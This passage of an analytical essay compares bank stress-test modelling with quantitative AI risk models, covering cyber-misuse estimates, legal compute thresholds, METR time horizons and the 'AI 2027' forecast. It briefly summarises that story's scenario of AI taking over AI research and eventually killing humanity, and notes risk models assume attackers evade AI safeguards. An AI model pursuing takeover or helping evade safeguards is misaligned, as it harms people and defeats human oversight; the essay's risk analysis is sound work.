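Even that version showed plenty of capital for most of the period, because the test covered only the loans the companies already had. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not have included the companies' largest source of losses. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 not to add future loans to the test, partly because this would make "an already complex model" more complex.

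Frame and colleagues argue that the model went stale partly because OFHEO published everything about it. To change the model, OFHEO had to publish a proposal, take comments and get clearance from other agencies. It also depended on Congress for its annual budget, while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. A regulator in this position might have avoided updating a secret model too. OFHEO could also have published a fixed procedure for re-estimating the model every quarter, which anyone with the data could have repeated.

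The case is weaker evidence of gaming. Frame and colleagues say that disclosure "would have allowed" the companies to take risks the model missed, but they do not measure whether the companies did so. Openness also did not lead outsiders to correct the model. Stiglitz and colleagues assessed how likely the scenario was, but that is little help in estimating the chance of default if the model underestimates losses within it.

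### How banks could game a published model

Suppose a published model predicts that any mortgage with a given credit score and down payment has a 4% chance of a total loss in a recession. A bank knows from its own records that borrowers with irregular incomes are twice as risky, and it charges them more interest. If it fills a $50 billion portfolio with these loans, the stress test still predicts a $2 billion loss, while the bank expects $4 billion. The extra interest also improves its test result. If the model were secret, the bank would not know whether the Fed accounted for irregular incomes, so switching to these loans might raise its capital requirement.

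The Fed had long described its models in outline, and from 2019 it published loss rates for groups of loans and for hypothetical portfolios. But it withheld the full equations and parameters. Michael Barr, a Fed governor and former head of supervision, defends this policy in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He expects full publication to lead banks to move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and to buy temporary hedges that reduce losses in the test but would be unrealistic to maintain in a crisis.

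Barr also warns of a "model monoculture". If banks know the Fed's model, they may invest less in their own and run their business to suit the Fed's. They would then tend to buy the same favourably treated assets and overlook the same risks. An error in the Fed's model affects how much capital banks hold even if the model is secret, but publishing the model means the error may also affect what they buy.

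The fourth premise of the case for simplifying weighs lost accuracy against added use, but it leaves out the accuracy a model can also lose because the people it is used to regulate can read it. That loss depends on who reads the model, not on how simple it is. The Fed could always read its own models, however complicated they were, and a bank's specialists can still understand a published model of several hundred pages. Most members of Congress and the public could not follow it. Publishing a complicated model may therefore help the banks more than anyone who wants to hold them to account.

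Nobody has a good estimate of how much more banks would game the tests if the models were public. Barr notes that the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to quantify it. Banks reported less risk once they calculated their own risk weights, which makes the worry plausible, though those banks controlled the model rather than just being able to read it.

### The banks' lawsuit and the new rules

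Banks had long complained that a secret calculation determined how much capital they needed. On 23 December 2024, the Fed announced that it would disclose its models and seek comment on them. Banking groups, including the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and the Ohio Bankers League, still sued within days. American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* describes their claim that the scenarios needed notice and comment, the process in which a US agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the public's responses. PwC's *Our Take* (2025) reports that the two sides agreed to pause the case while the Fed prepared its changes.

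The Fed proposed the changes in October 2025 by a vote of 6 to 1, with Barr against. Michelle Bowman, its head of supervision, makes the case for them in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Bowman, 2025). She argues that banks' requirements changed unpredictably from year to year and that banks had no meaningful way to appeal. In her view, publication helps banks to plan, lets outsiders improve the models and is a matter of due process. She also says that the Fed made its 2024 commitment in order to avoid litigation and should have acted sooner.

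Barr replies that public comment will make the test easier over time, because banks will object to anything that raises their requirements and stay silent about anything that makes the test too lenient. The October package already included new models for loan, trading and operational losses. Barr calculates that these would have raised capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about one percentage point, equivalent to $115 billion. In the earlier example, a change of that size would lower the bank's requirement from 9.5% to 8.5%.

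That estimate is about the content of the new models, which the Fed could have changed in secret. The proposal also presented a new revenue model as largely offsetting those changes. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the revenue model relies on banks' own estimates of income and expenses, which they will have an incentive to make optimistic. Other people can now examine this specific objection, which is one of the benefits Bowman claims for publication.

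In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept each bank's buffer unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate new ones from models that reflected public comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, called the existing buffers "outdated" and saw the freeze as the stagnation he had predicted. The freeze resembles what happened at OFHEO, but it is a delay during a change of system, and much shorter than the years OFHEO went without updating its model.

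In the June 2026 test, the banks took $708 billion of hypothetical losses and their combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points (Federal Reserve, 2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that this was the smallest fall since the Fed reformed the test in 2020. Barr had warned in February that changes to the models were making the test less severe. The result fits that warning, but a milder scenario or stronger banks could also explain it.

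The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6 to 1 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). According to a Chinese news report by 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the Fed will now seek public comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models, and from 2028 it will average each bank's two latest results. According to the same report, the Fed expects requirements to vary about 50% less from year to year, with no material change in their overall level.

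With averaging, a bank's buffer changes each year by half the difference between its latest result and its result two years earlier. If results vary independently from one year to the next, the typical change is half as large as it would be without averaging, which explains the 50% figure. But the buffer responds more slowly to a real change in risk. If the bank in the example becomes riskier, so that its capital falls by 6 points in the test instead of 4, its buffer rises by only 1 point in the first year.

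Some of the new rules may limit gaming and staleness. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the Fed will use whichever produces the larger loss, so a bank cannot protect itself by hedging against only one. The 2025 proposal also moved the date of the tested balance sheets from 31 December to 30 September (ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025)). If the Fed publishes its proposed scenarios in October, as it did in 2025, banks will see them too late to adjust those balance sheets. The Fed must seek comment only on material changes to its models, which should leave it freer than OFHEO to update its estimates. It also does not depend on Congress for its budget.

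The banking groups welcomed the rules and said public participation would make the test more accurate. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the Fed should use the increasingly "hollow" exercise to look for weaknesses rather than to set capital. In September 2025, Barr had suggested something similar, in which regulation would set standard buffers and supervisors would add more for particular banks where necessary. This would reduce the reward for gaming the test, because a good result would no longer automatically lower a bank's requirement. But it would also give supervisors more discretion over individual banks, and banks could object to that on the same due process grounds.

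### The interest-rate rise that the tests left out

Despite its secrecy, the Fed's test missed a major risk, rising interest rates. The scenario for 2022 had unemployment rising to 10%, short-term interest rates staying near zero and long-term rates falling. By February 2023, the Fed had raised its main rate by 4.5 percentage points in less than a year, but the scenario it published that month had short-term rates falling back to near zero. Silicon Valley Bank failed a month later.

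A stress test in which interest rates fall can make a bank look stronger even if it is vulnerable to rising rates. Suppose a bank holds $100 billion of bonds that lose about 6% of their value for each percentage point that rates rise. If rates fall by one point in the test, the bonds gain about $6 billion. If rates then rise by three points in reality, they lose about $18 billion. Holding more of these bonds would improve the bank's test result while increasing its actual loss.

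None of the three large banks that failed in 2023 had taken the Fed's test. Silicon Valley Bank was due to take it for the first time in 2024, and Signature Bank and First Republic weren't covered because the Fed tests holding companies and they had none. But the omission also affected what a pass meant for the banks that did take the test. Bank of America passed in 2022, ended that year with about $109 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, and survived because its depositors stayed.

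Adding a rise in interest rates to the scenario would not alone have revealed the weakness at Silicon Valley Bank, because the test used the regulatory measure of capital, which left out the bank's unrealised losses, and did not model depositors withdrawing their money.

OFHEO's much-criticised test did include a rise in rates, because the 1992 law required it. If the ten-year rate had recently averaged 4%, the companies had to show that they could survive an increase to 7%, as well as a fall. Barr argues that fixed rules for scenarios will make it harder to test for unusual risks, but discretion did not guarantee that the Fed would test for them. It included a sharp rise in long-term rates in the milder of its two recession scenarios in 2014 and 2015, but not in its 2022 scenario. Because the Fed published its scenarios each year, anyone could have seen that the rise was missing, but the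 Fed was not obliged to respond to objections. Under the new rules it will have to consider them, though the banks with the most to lose from a harsher scenario are unlikely to ask for one.

In 2024, the Fed added exploratory scenarios, including one in which inflation and interest rates rose and banks had to pay more to keep deposits. It published only combined results and did not use them to set capital requirements. Banks gain nothing by gaming these scenarios, but a bank that does badly in one does not automatically have to hold more capital.

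## AI risk models and the simple measures that laws use

Bank supervisors can compare a stress test with past recessions and bank failures, but researchers who model catastrophic risks from AI have no such record because no AI catastrophe has occurred. The quantitative models they have built are mostly of cyberattacks, for which at least the ordinary losses are on record. Lawmakers have not waited for these models, and the main AI laws in Europe and the United States rely on much simpler quantities, such as the computing power used to train an AI model or the developer's annual revenue.

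### From benchmark scores to dollars

The non-profit SaferAI led development of a six-step method for estimating such risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in general terms, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

The first step is to choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gives hundreds of possible attacks. The researchers kept nine, ranging from an amateur redirecting invoices to state spies stealing secrets. They favoured attacks that are common, realistic and likely to become easier with AI.

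In the second step, they break each scenario into four quantities:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of each step, because an attacker has to complete all of them, such as getting into the network, gaining control of it and copying the data. Suppose an attack has nine steps and each works 74% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds about 7% of the time. If AI raises each step to 79%, the attack succeeds about 12% of the time. An expert who overestimates every step by five percentage points would also arrive at 12% when the true figure is 7%.

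The third step is to estimate a baseline without AI from past data. In one scenario, gangs of about ten people hold smaller companies to ransom. The researchers estimate that 10 gangs make 200 attempts each a year, that 6.4% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, for a total of $102 million a year. To estimate the number of gangs, they started with 700 criminal groups and individuals and assumed that 200 were gangs of this size, that 40% of those attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. Their plausible range for the number of gangs is 1 to 40.

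A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, the team secretly falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and deliberate errors.

In the fourth step, the researchers choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to represent what an AI model can do. They use Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws, and rank the tasks by difficulty. In the fifth step, experts use the benchmarks to estimate the quantities in the risk model, such as how likely a gang would be to break into a network if it had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. In the sixth step, a computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from an expert's stated range and multiplies the values,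 which produces a distribution of yearly losses.

The fifth step is the weakest. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each had to give 50 estimates for a single scenario. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. In the one scenario that both the model and the human experts estimated, the model's probabilities were close to the human ones, but its estimated increases in total losses were much smaller, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

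In seven of the nine scenarios, AI with the best benchmark scores of October 2025 raised expected losses. It lowered them in the other two, espionage by states and ransom attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts, who thought that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. The method calculates an average as (low + 4 × best guess + high)/6. With a best guess of 10 and a range of 1 to 40, the average is 13.5. If an estimator keeps the best guess but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the average falls to 10, so expected losses can drop by about a quarter even if nobody thinks attacks have become less likely.

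The largest increase was in the scenario with fraudulent emails, although neither benchmark tests whether an AI model can write a persuasive email. The risk models also leave out any response by defenders and assume that criminals can get around the safeguards on AI models. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, but thinks they can help rank risks. The two reversed scenarios are a reason to be careful with the ranking too.

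### A network for judging a threshold

A regulator may need to know only whether a risk has become intolerable, not the expected loss. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to judge this. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each quantity has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. Murray and colleagues also store their calculations as Bayesian networks, but each of their networks follows one kind of attack from start to finish. Jackson and colleagues want to connect everything that determines whether a threshold is crossed, including defences.

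Suppose the threshold is a dangerous rise in successful email fraud, and reaching it depends on whether AI can write tailored messages and whether email filters keep up.

| AI can write tailored messages | Filters keep up | Chance of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 70% |
| Yes | Yes | 20% |
| No | No | 20% |
| No | Yes | 5% |

If analysts give AI a 50% chance of having the ability and filters a 60% chance of keeping up, weighting the four rows gives a 26% chance of crossing the threshold. If a test then shows that AI has the ability, only the first two rows apply and the chance rises to 40%. An official can see which piece of evidence changed the result and by how much. But the table grows quickly as causes are added. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows, and experts would have to supply most of the entries.

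Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with evidence on phishing, which uses messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. In one experiment they cite, 54% of recipients clicked on links in messages from a fully automated AI system, about the same share as for messages written by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. They also cite industry counts of phishing attacks, which rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. This rise is poor evidence about AI, because the same industry group had already counted about 1.27 million attacks in the third quarter of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

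The network cannot determine what level of risk is intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues call a societal question rather than a statistical one. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot represent attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other.

### Doubts among the modellers

The researchers who developed both methods then held a workshop with 22 experts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that participants were sceptical about making the models more complex. Where evidence is sparse, extra detail may give a false sense of accuracy, and the results may depend heavily on assumptions with little support. Detailed models of bank failure had a similar problem, because there were too few failures to learn from.

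One difficulty is that the quantities in a model may depend on each other. With k quantities there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated, which is 10 pairs for five quantities and 45 for ten. Most current models assume that there are no correlations, but an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. In the attack with nine steps, the chance that every step succeeds is 7% if the steps are independent, but 74% if a single skill decides them all. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking experts to estimate each step's chance of success assuming that the previous step succeeded. They still treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more criminals.

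Murray and colleagues point out that splitting a step into smaller ones makes it easier for experts to estimate and shows defenders where to act. But each expert may imagine a different route through the smaller steps, so that the combined estimate describes no attack that could happen. An expert who estimates the whole step at once can allow for routes that nobody has listed.

Any list of scenarios is also incomplete, so the workshop participants thought that many current models give a lower bound on the total risk. A regulator can justify stopping a release if the lower bound is above the threshold, but a lower bound below the threshold doesn't justify approval, because the missing scenarios could bring the total risk above it.

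No one can check the models against past catastrophes either. Participants suggested partial checks, such as comparing the estimate for one step with the results of a trial in which novices attempt that step with and without AI. They also suggested testing whether the same quantities in a model still matter most when the experts' estimates change, though a model could pass this test and be wrong.

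Participants expected to need different models for different questions. A regulator checking whether a risk has crossed a threshold needs a model that is accurate near that threshold, while one comparing safeguards needs a model that traces how each safeguard reduces harm. The workshop paper also recommends combining models, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. But while epidemiologists could check their ensemble's forecasts of COVID-19 deaths every week, nobody can yet tell which AI risk models deserve more weight. Agreement among models is also weak evidence if they use the same few experts.

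Unlike bank stress tests, these models might help attackers if published, because they describe in detail how AI could assist an attack. Participants therefore favoured sharing a model's general findings widely, but its detailed scenarios, numbers and structure only with trusted technical bodies. They also thought that an organisation that helps a developer build a risk model should not later audit it.

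### Computing power, revenue and the size of a disaster

Governments have mostly left these methods to the companies. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it, as Jackson and colleagues note in the workshop paper. Lawmakers chose simple measures to decide which developers and risks the rules cover.

| Measure | Value | What it stands in for |
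|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁵ operations in the EU, 10²⁶ in California and New York | How capable, and so how dangerous, a model could be |
| Developer's annual revenue | More than $500 million in California and New York | Ability to bear the cost of the rules |
| Harm from a single incident | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in California | Which risks count as catastrophic |

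Computing power has a practical advantage over every other measure of danger: developers can calculate it before they have built the model. For a language model, the number of operations is roughly

6 × adjustable parameters × units of training text

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ and below the American ones. When EU negotiators agreed on their threshold in December 2023, the European Commission believed that only OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini exceeded it. California's threshold is the same as the one in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

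Training compute becomes a less reliable measure of a model's capability when developers find ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold, yet the model rivalled leading American models on many benchmarks. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. Developers can also make a trained model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and training compute does not include those operations.

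California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed a bill that covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold but mostly requires developers to disclose how they manage risks. A poor proxy does less damage in such a law because it determines who must publish documents rather than who may release a model.

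The EU also considers factors other than computing power. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. These provisions let officials correct a proxy as it becomes outdated, which the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed to do with its stress test.

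Lawmakers chose revenue, which is a proxy for a developer's resources rather than for danger, to spare start-ups and universities. In California, any developer above the computing threshold must report serious incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally used training costs, but the governor and legislature later agreed on the same revenue cut-off. This cut-off exempts a company that has billions from investors and can afford a safety team, but has no product to sell and so no revenue.

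The definition of a catastrophe differs from the other measures because nobody can measure a catastrophe in advance. It specifies which risks developers should assess, and legislators can easily agree on its round numbers. But it applies to a single incident. In the baseline for ransom attacks on smaller companies, about 128 successful attacks a year cost $0.8 million each. If AI increased the number of attacks tenfold, total losses would exceed $1 billion a year, but no single attack would come close to meeting the definition.

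The law also does not state how likely a catastrophe must be before a developer has to act. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks. Aviation rules are more exact. Murray and colleagues point out that American regulators require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Aircraft makers can meet this standard because they can test parts and study past accidents. Lawmakers could easily set a similar limit for AI, but no developer could currently show that it had met it.

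### Companies' own thresholds

The capability thresholds that companies set for themselves fall between the legal proxies and the risk models. A company promises stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. SB 53 and the EU code both rely on such thresholds because companies know their models better than legislators do and can revise a threshold faster than a parliament can amend a law.

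In their paper on Bayesian networks, Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds then in force. Most depended on words such as "meaningful", "material" or "significant", but a few contained numbers. The start-up Magic's threshold included a tenfold cut in the cost of finding unknown software flaws, and Meta's included finding flaws that would take human experts a month or more. OpenAI's early framework proposed a threshold of doubling an attacker's productivity, but the company later dropped it for unknown reasons.

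Many companies also measure a model against what is already available, including other AI models. This can hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose a company regards a 50% increase in attackers' productivity as significant, and each new model adds 20% to the one before. No model crosses the threshold, but after five models attackers are about 2.5 times as productive. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as attackers without AI, would reveal the total increase.

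A capability threshold may also be a poor guide to harm. The same ability is more dangerous if many criminals want to use it, or if defenders are slow to repair the flaws it exploits. The main argument for risk models is that they can include such factors, but companies have to estimate most of these, while they can test a capability directly.

### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced a more legible measure of capability in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR's researchers timed people on software and research tasks lasting from seconds to many hours, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results. In simplified form:

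chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^b)

Here b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and b = 0.86, a model succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached roughly an hour. That trend is easy to describe and to extrapolate.

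The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that the time people need for a task is a poor measure of how hard it is for a machine, and that a 50% success rate is arbitrary. In METR's own results, the horizon depends heavily on which people the AI is compared with. On some of METR's internal software tasks, programmers new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as those who maintained it, so the same AI models would have had much shorter horizons if compared with the maintainers. In August 2025, METR also found that a leading model from earlier that year wrote code that passed automatic tests in 38% of a small set of realistic tasks, but none of the code was ready to use without changes.

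In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and doubled the number that take people more than eight hours. With the new set, it found that the horizon had doubled about every four months since 2023. But AI models were improving faster than METR could write long tasks. When it tested Claude Opus 4.6 that February, it estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. The single number is easy to read, but a summary without the interval omits most of what METR knows about the estimate's accuracy.

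The time horizon measure has influenced how some officials track AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every eight months. This is conceptual use, because the institute's staff adopted a way of describing progress. It does not show that the measure changed a minister's decision.

### "AI 2027"

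"AI 2027", the best-known narrative about AI risk, also uses the time horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In one ending, a race with China continues and AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, the leading company slows down and people keep control of AI.

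AI 2027 was published with supporting forecasts, including a model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. One version extends METR's time-horizon trend but assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next two take 4.05 and 3.65 months, and infinitely many doublings take 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whether it starts at one second or one hour.

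A physicist who writes as titotal pointed this out in June 2025. He also argued that the curve fitted past data badly and that a graph the authors had circulated did not show their actual model. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. A new version in December 2025 forecast full automation of coding about three years later than the original, mainly because it assumed less acceleration from AI before that point. During 2026 the authors moved their own estimates earlier again.

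The open model worked as a model should, since an outsider found errors and the authors corrected them. The narrative could not change in the same way, because its date is in its title. The authors had considered 2027 the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo's median forecast was already 2028 when the story came out. Readers who took the scenario for a forecast would have missed that difference, much as ministers mistook worst cases for forecasts during the pandemic.

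The evidence that "AI 2027" influenced officials is anecdotal. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told *The New York Times* that he had read it. When the interviewer raised a possible pause in AI development, Vance said he did not know whether the United States could pause if China did not. Two months later, the administration published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race". The story warns against a race. Vance may have drawn the opposite lesson from it, or it may not have affected him. One interview is not enough to tell which, or to show that any policy would have been different without the story.

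### Whether it is too early for numbers

The weaknesses of these models support the view that quantifying catastrophic AI risk is premature. The inputs are mostly expert guesses, the experts disagree, and there are no outcomes to check the guesses against. A dollar figure can make guesses look like measurements. Officials may repeat a published figure without its range, as the Covid Inquiry's summary did with the estimate of 23,000 deaths.

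The reply is that people who avoid numbers still make guesses but leave them unstated, so nobody can check or dispute them. An official who says that AI has "significantly" increased the risk of ransom attacks must have some idea of how many gangs exist, how often they succeed and what AI changes. As Murray and colleagues point out, a claim worded this way is also hard to prove wrong. By contrast, if a model predicts that damage will increase tenfold and recorded losses do not change, its builders have to find out why.

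The estimate of 10 ransom gangs shows the strength of this reply. A critic who thinks that far more than 40% of gangs both steal and encrypt data can change that number and see how the total changes, which would be impossible with a statement like "few gangs carry out such attacks". The reply justifies writing the guesses down, but it does not show that they are good enough to use in deciding whether a company may release a model, and the researchers do not claim that they are.

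The simple legal measures also involve guesswork. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations reflects a judgement about how dangerous models trained with that much computation are, and the EU would need something like a risk model to tell whether 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ would be better. But a developer can tell whether its model exceeds the threshold without settling that question.

Controlled trials could replace some of the experts' guesses with measurements. Researchers could have novices attempt one step of an attack with and without AI, then compare the difference with what the experts had estimated. Murray and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and cannot cover state spies or AI models that do not exist yet. The trials would still show whether experts tend to guess too high or too low, which nobody knows yet.

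## How much to simplify an AI risk model: a worked example

Few officials could follow the nine cyber models described above. Modellers in this position have to decide how much detail to remove before they report a result. The fourth premise of the case for simplifying, that the accuracy lost costs less than the added use gains, turns that decision into a calculation. Let u be the chance that officials act on a model, and V the value of their acting on it, compared with what they would have done otherwise. A simple version does more good than the full one when

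u(simple) × V(simple) > u(full) × V(full)

Suppose the right action is worth $100 million and the wrong one loses $100 million. The full model always identifies the right action, so its V is 100, but officials act on it only 20% of the time, so its expected value is 0.2 × 100 = 20. The simple version is right 80% of the time, so its V is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. If officials act on it half the time, its expected value is 0.5 × 60 = 30, so simplifying is worthwhile.

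With these chances of use, the simple version is still better if it is right more than 70% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, its V is −20 and its expected value is −10. Making it more popular then increases the expected loss, which reaches 16 at a u of 0.8.

Modellers rarely know u. They could estimate it by asking officials to write down a decision before and after seeing the model, or by randomly giving some officials the full version and others the simple version. About 40 officials in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a u of 50% from one of 20%. Distinguishing 25% from 20% would take about 1,100 in each group, far more than the number of people who regulate AI. The Brazilian experiment with mayors had 1,818 participants and still produced a very uncertain estimate.

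A modeller who cannot measure u can still calculate how much simplifying the model would have to raise it to be worthwhile. In the example, u must be at least 100/60, or about 1.67, times as high for the simple version as for the full model. None of the experiments on officials compared a simple model with a detailed one, so nobody knows whether a gain of that size is realistic.

### What one dropped detail costs

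Suppose an attacker must complete five steps to steal a company's data, with the help of an AI model whose ability is uncertain. The model is equally likely to give the attacker a 0.5 or 0.7 chance of success at every step.

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is weaker | 0.5⁵ | 3.1% |
| The AI is stronger | 0.7⁵ | 16.8% |
| Average of the two cases | (3.1% + 16.8%)/2 | 10.0% |
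| Shortcut: the average chance at every step | 0.6⁵ | 7.8% |

The correct answer is 10.0%, so the shortcut understates the risk by about a fifth. Raising the chance at each step from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 9.0 percentage points to the result, while lowering it to 0.5 removes only 4.7. In slides on nuclear risk assessment, Deng (2018) relates this kind of gap to Jensen's inequality, by which the average of the results on a curve that bends upwards is at least as high as the result for the average input.

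The shortcut would be exact if the chance at each step were 0.5 or 0.7 independently of the other steps. It fails because the same AI helps with all five. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a coin flip to illustrate the problem. If two steps each depend on the same flip, each has a 50% chance of success, and multiplying gives 25% for the pair. The pair's actual chance is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, but zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. Accurate estimates for each step can therefore produce a total that is too low or too high.

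Modellers can still multiply the steps' chances if they ask experts how likely each step is, assuming all the earlier ones have succeeded. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines each step's chance this way. In the example, the chances rise from 60% at the first step to 62%, 63%, 65% and 66%, because each success makes it more likely that the AI is the stronger one. Their product is 10.0%. An expert who considered only the immediately preceding step would reach 8.7%, so the question has to mention all the earlier steps.

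As a further precaution when combining experts' estimates, Murray and colleagues draw all the values in each run from the same expert. If one expert had answered 0.5 throughout and another 0.7, this method would give a combined estimate of 10.0%, while mixing their answers would give 7.8%.

The error grows quickly with longer chains and greater uncertainty.

| Steps | Possible chance at each step | Correct average | Shortcut | Risk understated by |
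|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 or 0.7 | 10.0% | 7.8% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.5 or 0.7 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 59% |
| 5 | 0.3 or 0.9 | 29.6% | 7.8% | 74% |

The opposite assumption, that a single skill determines the outcome of all five steps, would give 60% in the original example. Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu describe a similar choice in earthquake safety assessment. They warn that assuming components fail either independently or all together can hide important contributors to the risk or make an assessment look more cautious than it is.

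How much harm the shortcut does depends on the decision. Suppose a regulator will restrict the AI if more than a certain share of attacks would succeed. The shortcut leads to the right decision if the limit is 5%, but to the wrong one if it is 9%. If the modeller does not know the limit and considers any value up to 20% equally likely, there is an 11% chance that it lies between 7.8% and 10.0%, where the shortcut leads to the wrong decision. With the same stakes as before, V falls from 100 to 0.89 × 100 − 0.11 × 100 = 78. To make up for that, the shortcut would have to raise u from 20% to about 26%.

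It probably would not, because this detail is easy to keep. The modeller can report that about 3% of attacks would succeed if the AI is weaker and 17% if it is stronger. An official can understand those two figures as easily as "7.8%", and will also learn that it is worth testing which AI they have.

### What else simplifying can remove

A single figure hides rare but very large losses. If there is a 90% chance that attacks will cost $10 million a year and a 10% chance that they will cost $1 billion, the average is $109 million and the most likely value is $10 million. An official given either figure would not know to prepare for a loss of $1 billion. Murray and colleagues found that, in the ransomware scenario that human experts estimated, extreme values pulled the average above the middle half of the distribution. The human estimates became more lopsided in this way as the AI's assumed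 ability increased. The simulated experts' estimates showed no clear pattern, so replacing people with a language model may also remove this information.

Most short models also omit feedback. If AI makes attacks 50% more likely to succeed, and the extra profit attracts 50% more attackers, losses rise by 125%. Defenders may then respond and bring losses down. Attackers also change their methods. Murray and colleagues mention the ransomware group Clop, which used to encrypt and steal its victims' data but now increasingly only steals it. A model that assumes every attack includes encryption would miss these newer attacks.

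Averaging the estimates of several models hides how much they disagree. Two models that put the success rate at 1% and 19% average 10%, and so do two that put it at 9% and 11%. An official could reasonably act on the second pair, but should ask why the first two differ so much.

Finally, a total does not show which safeguards would help most. Murray and colleagues multiply the quantities in their models, so they measure each one's contribution by the logarithm of the factor by which it increases. If AI doubles the number of attempts and quadruples the chance of success, losses rise eightfold, and the chance of success accounts for log 4/log 8, or two-thirds, of the increase. None of the four main quantities dominated across the scenarios. Within an attack, AI tended to help most with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage, but this varied a lot.

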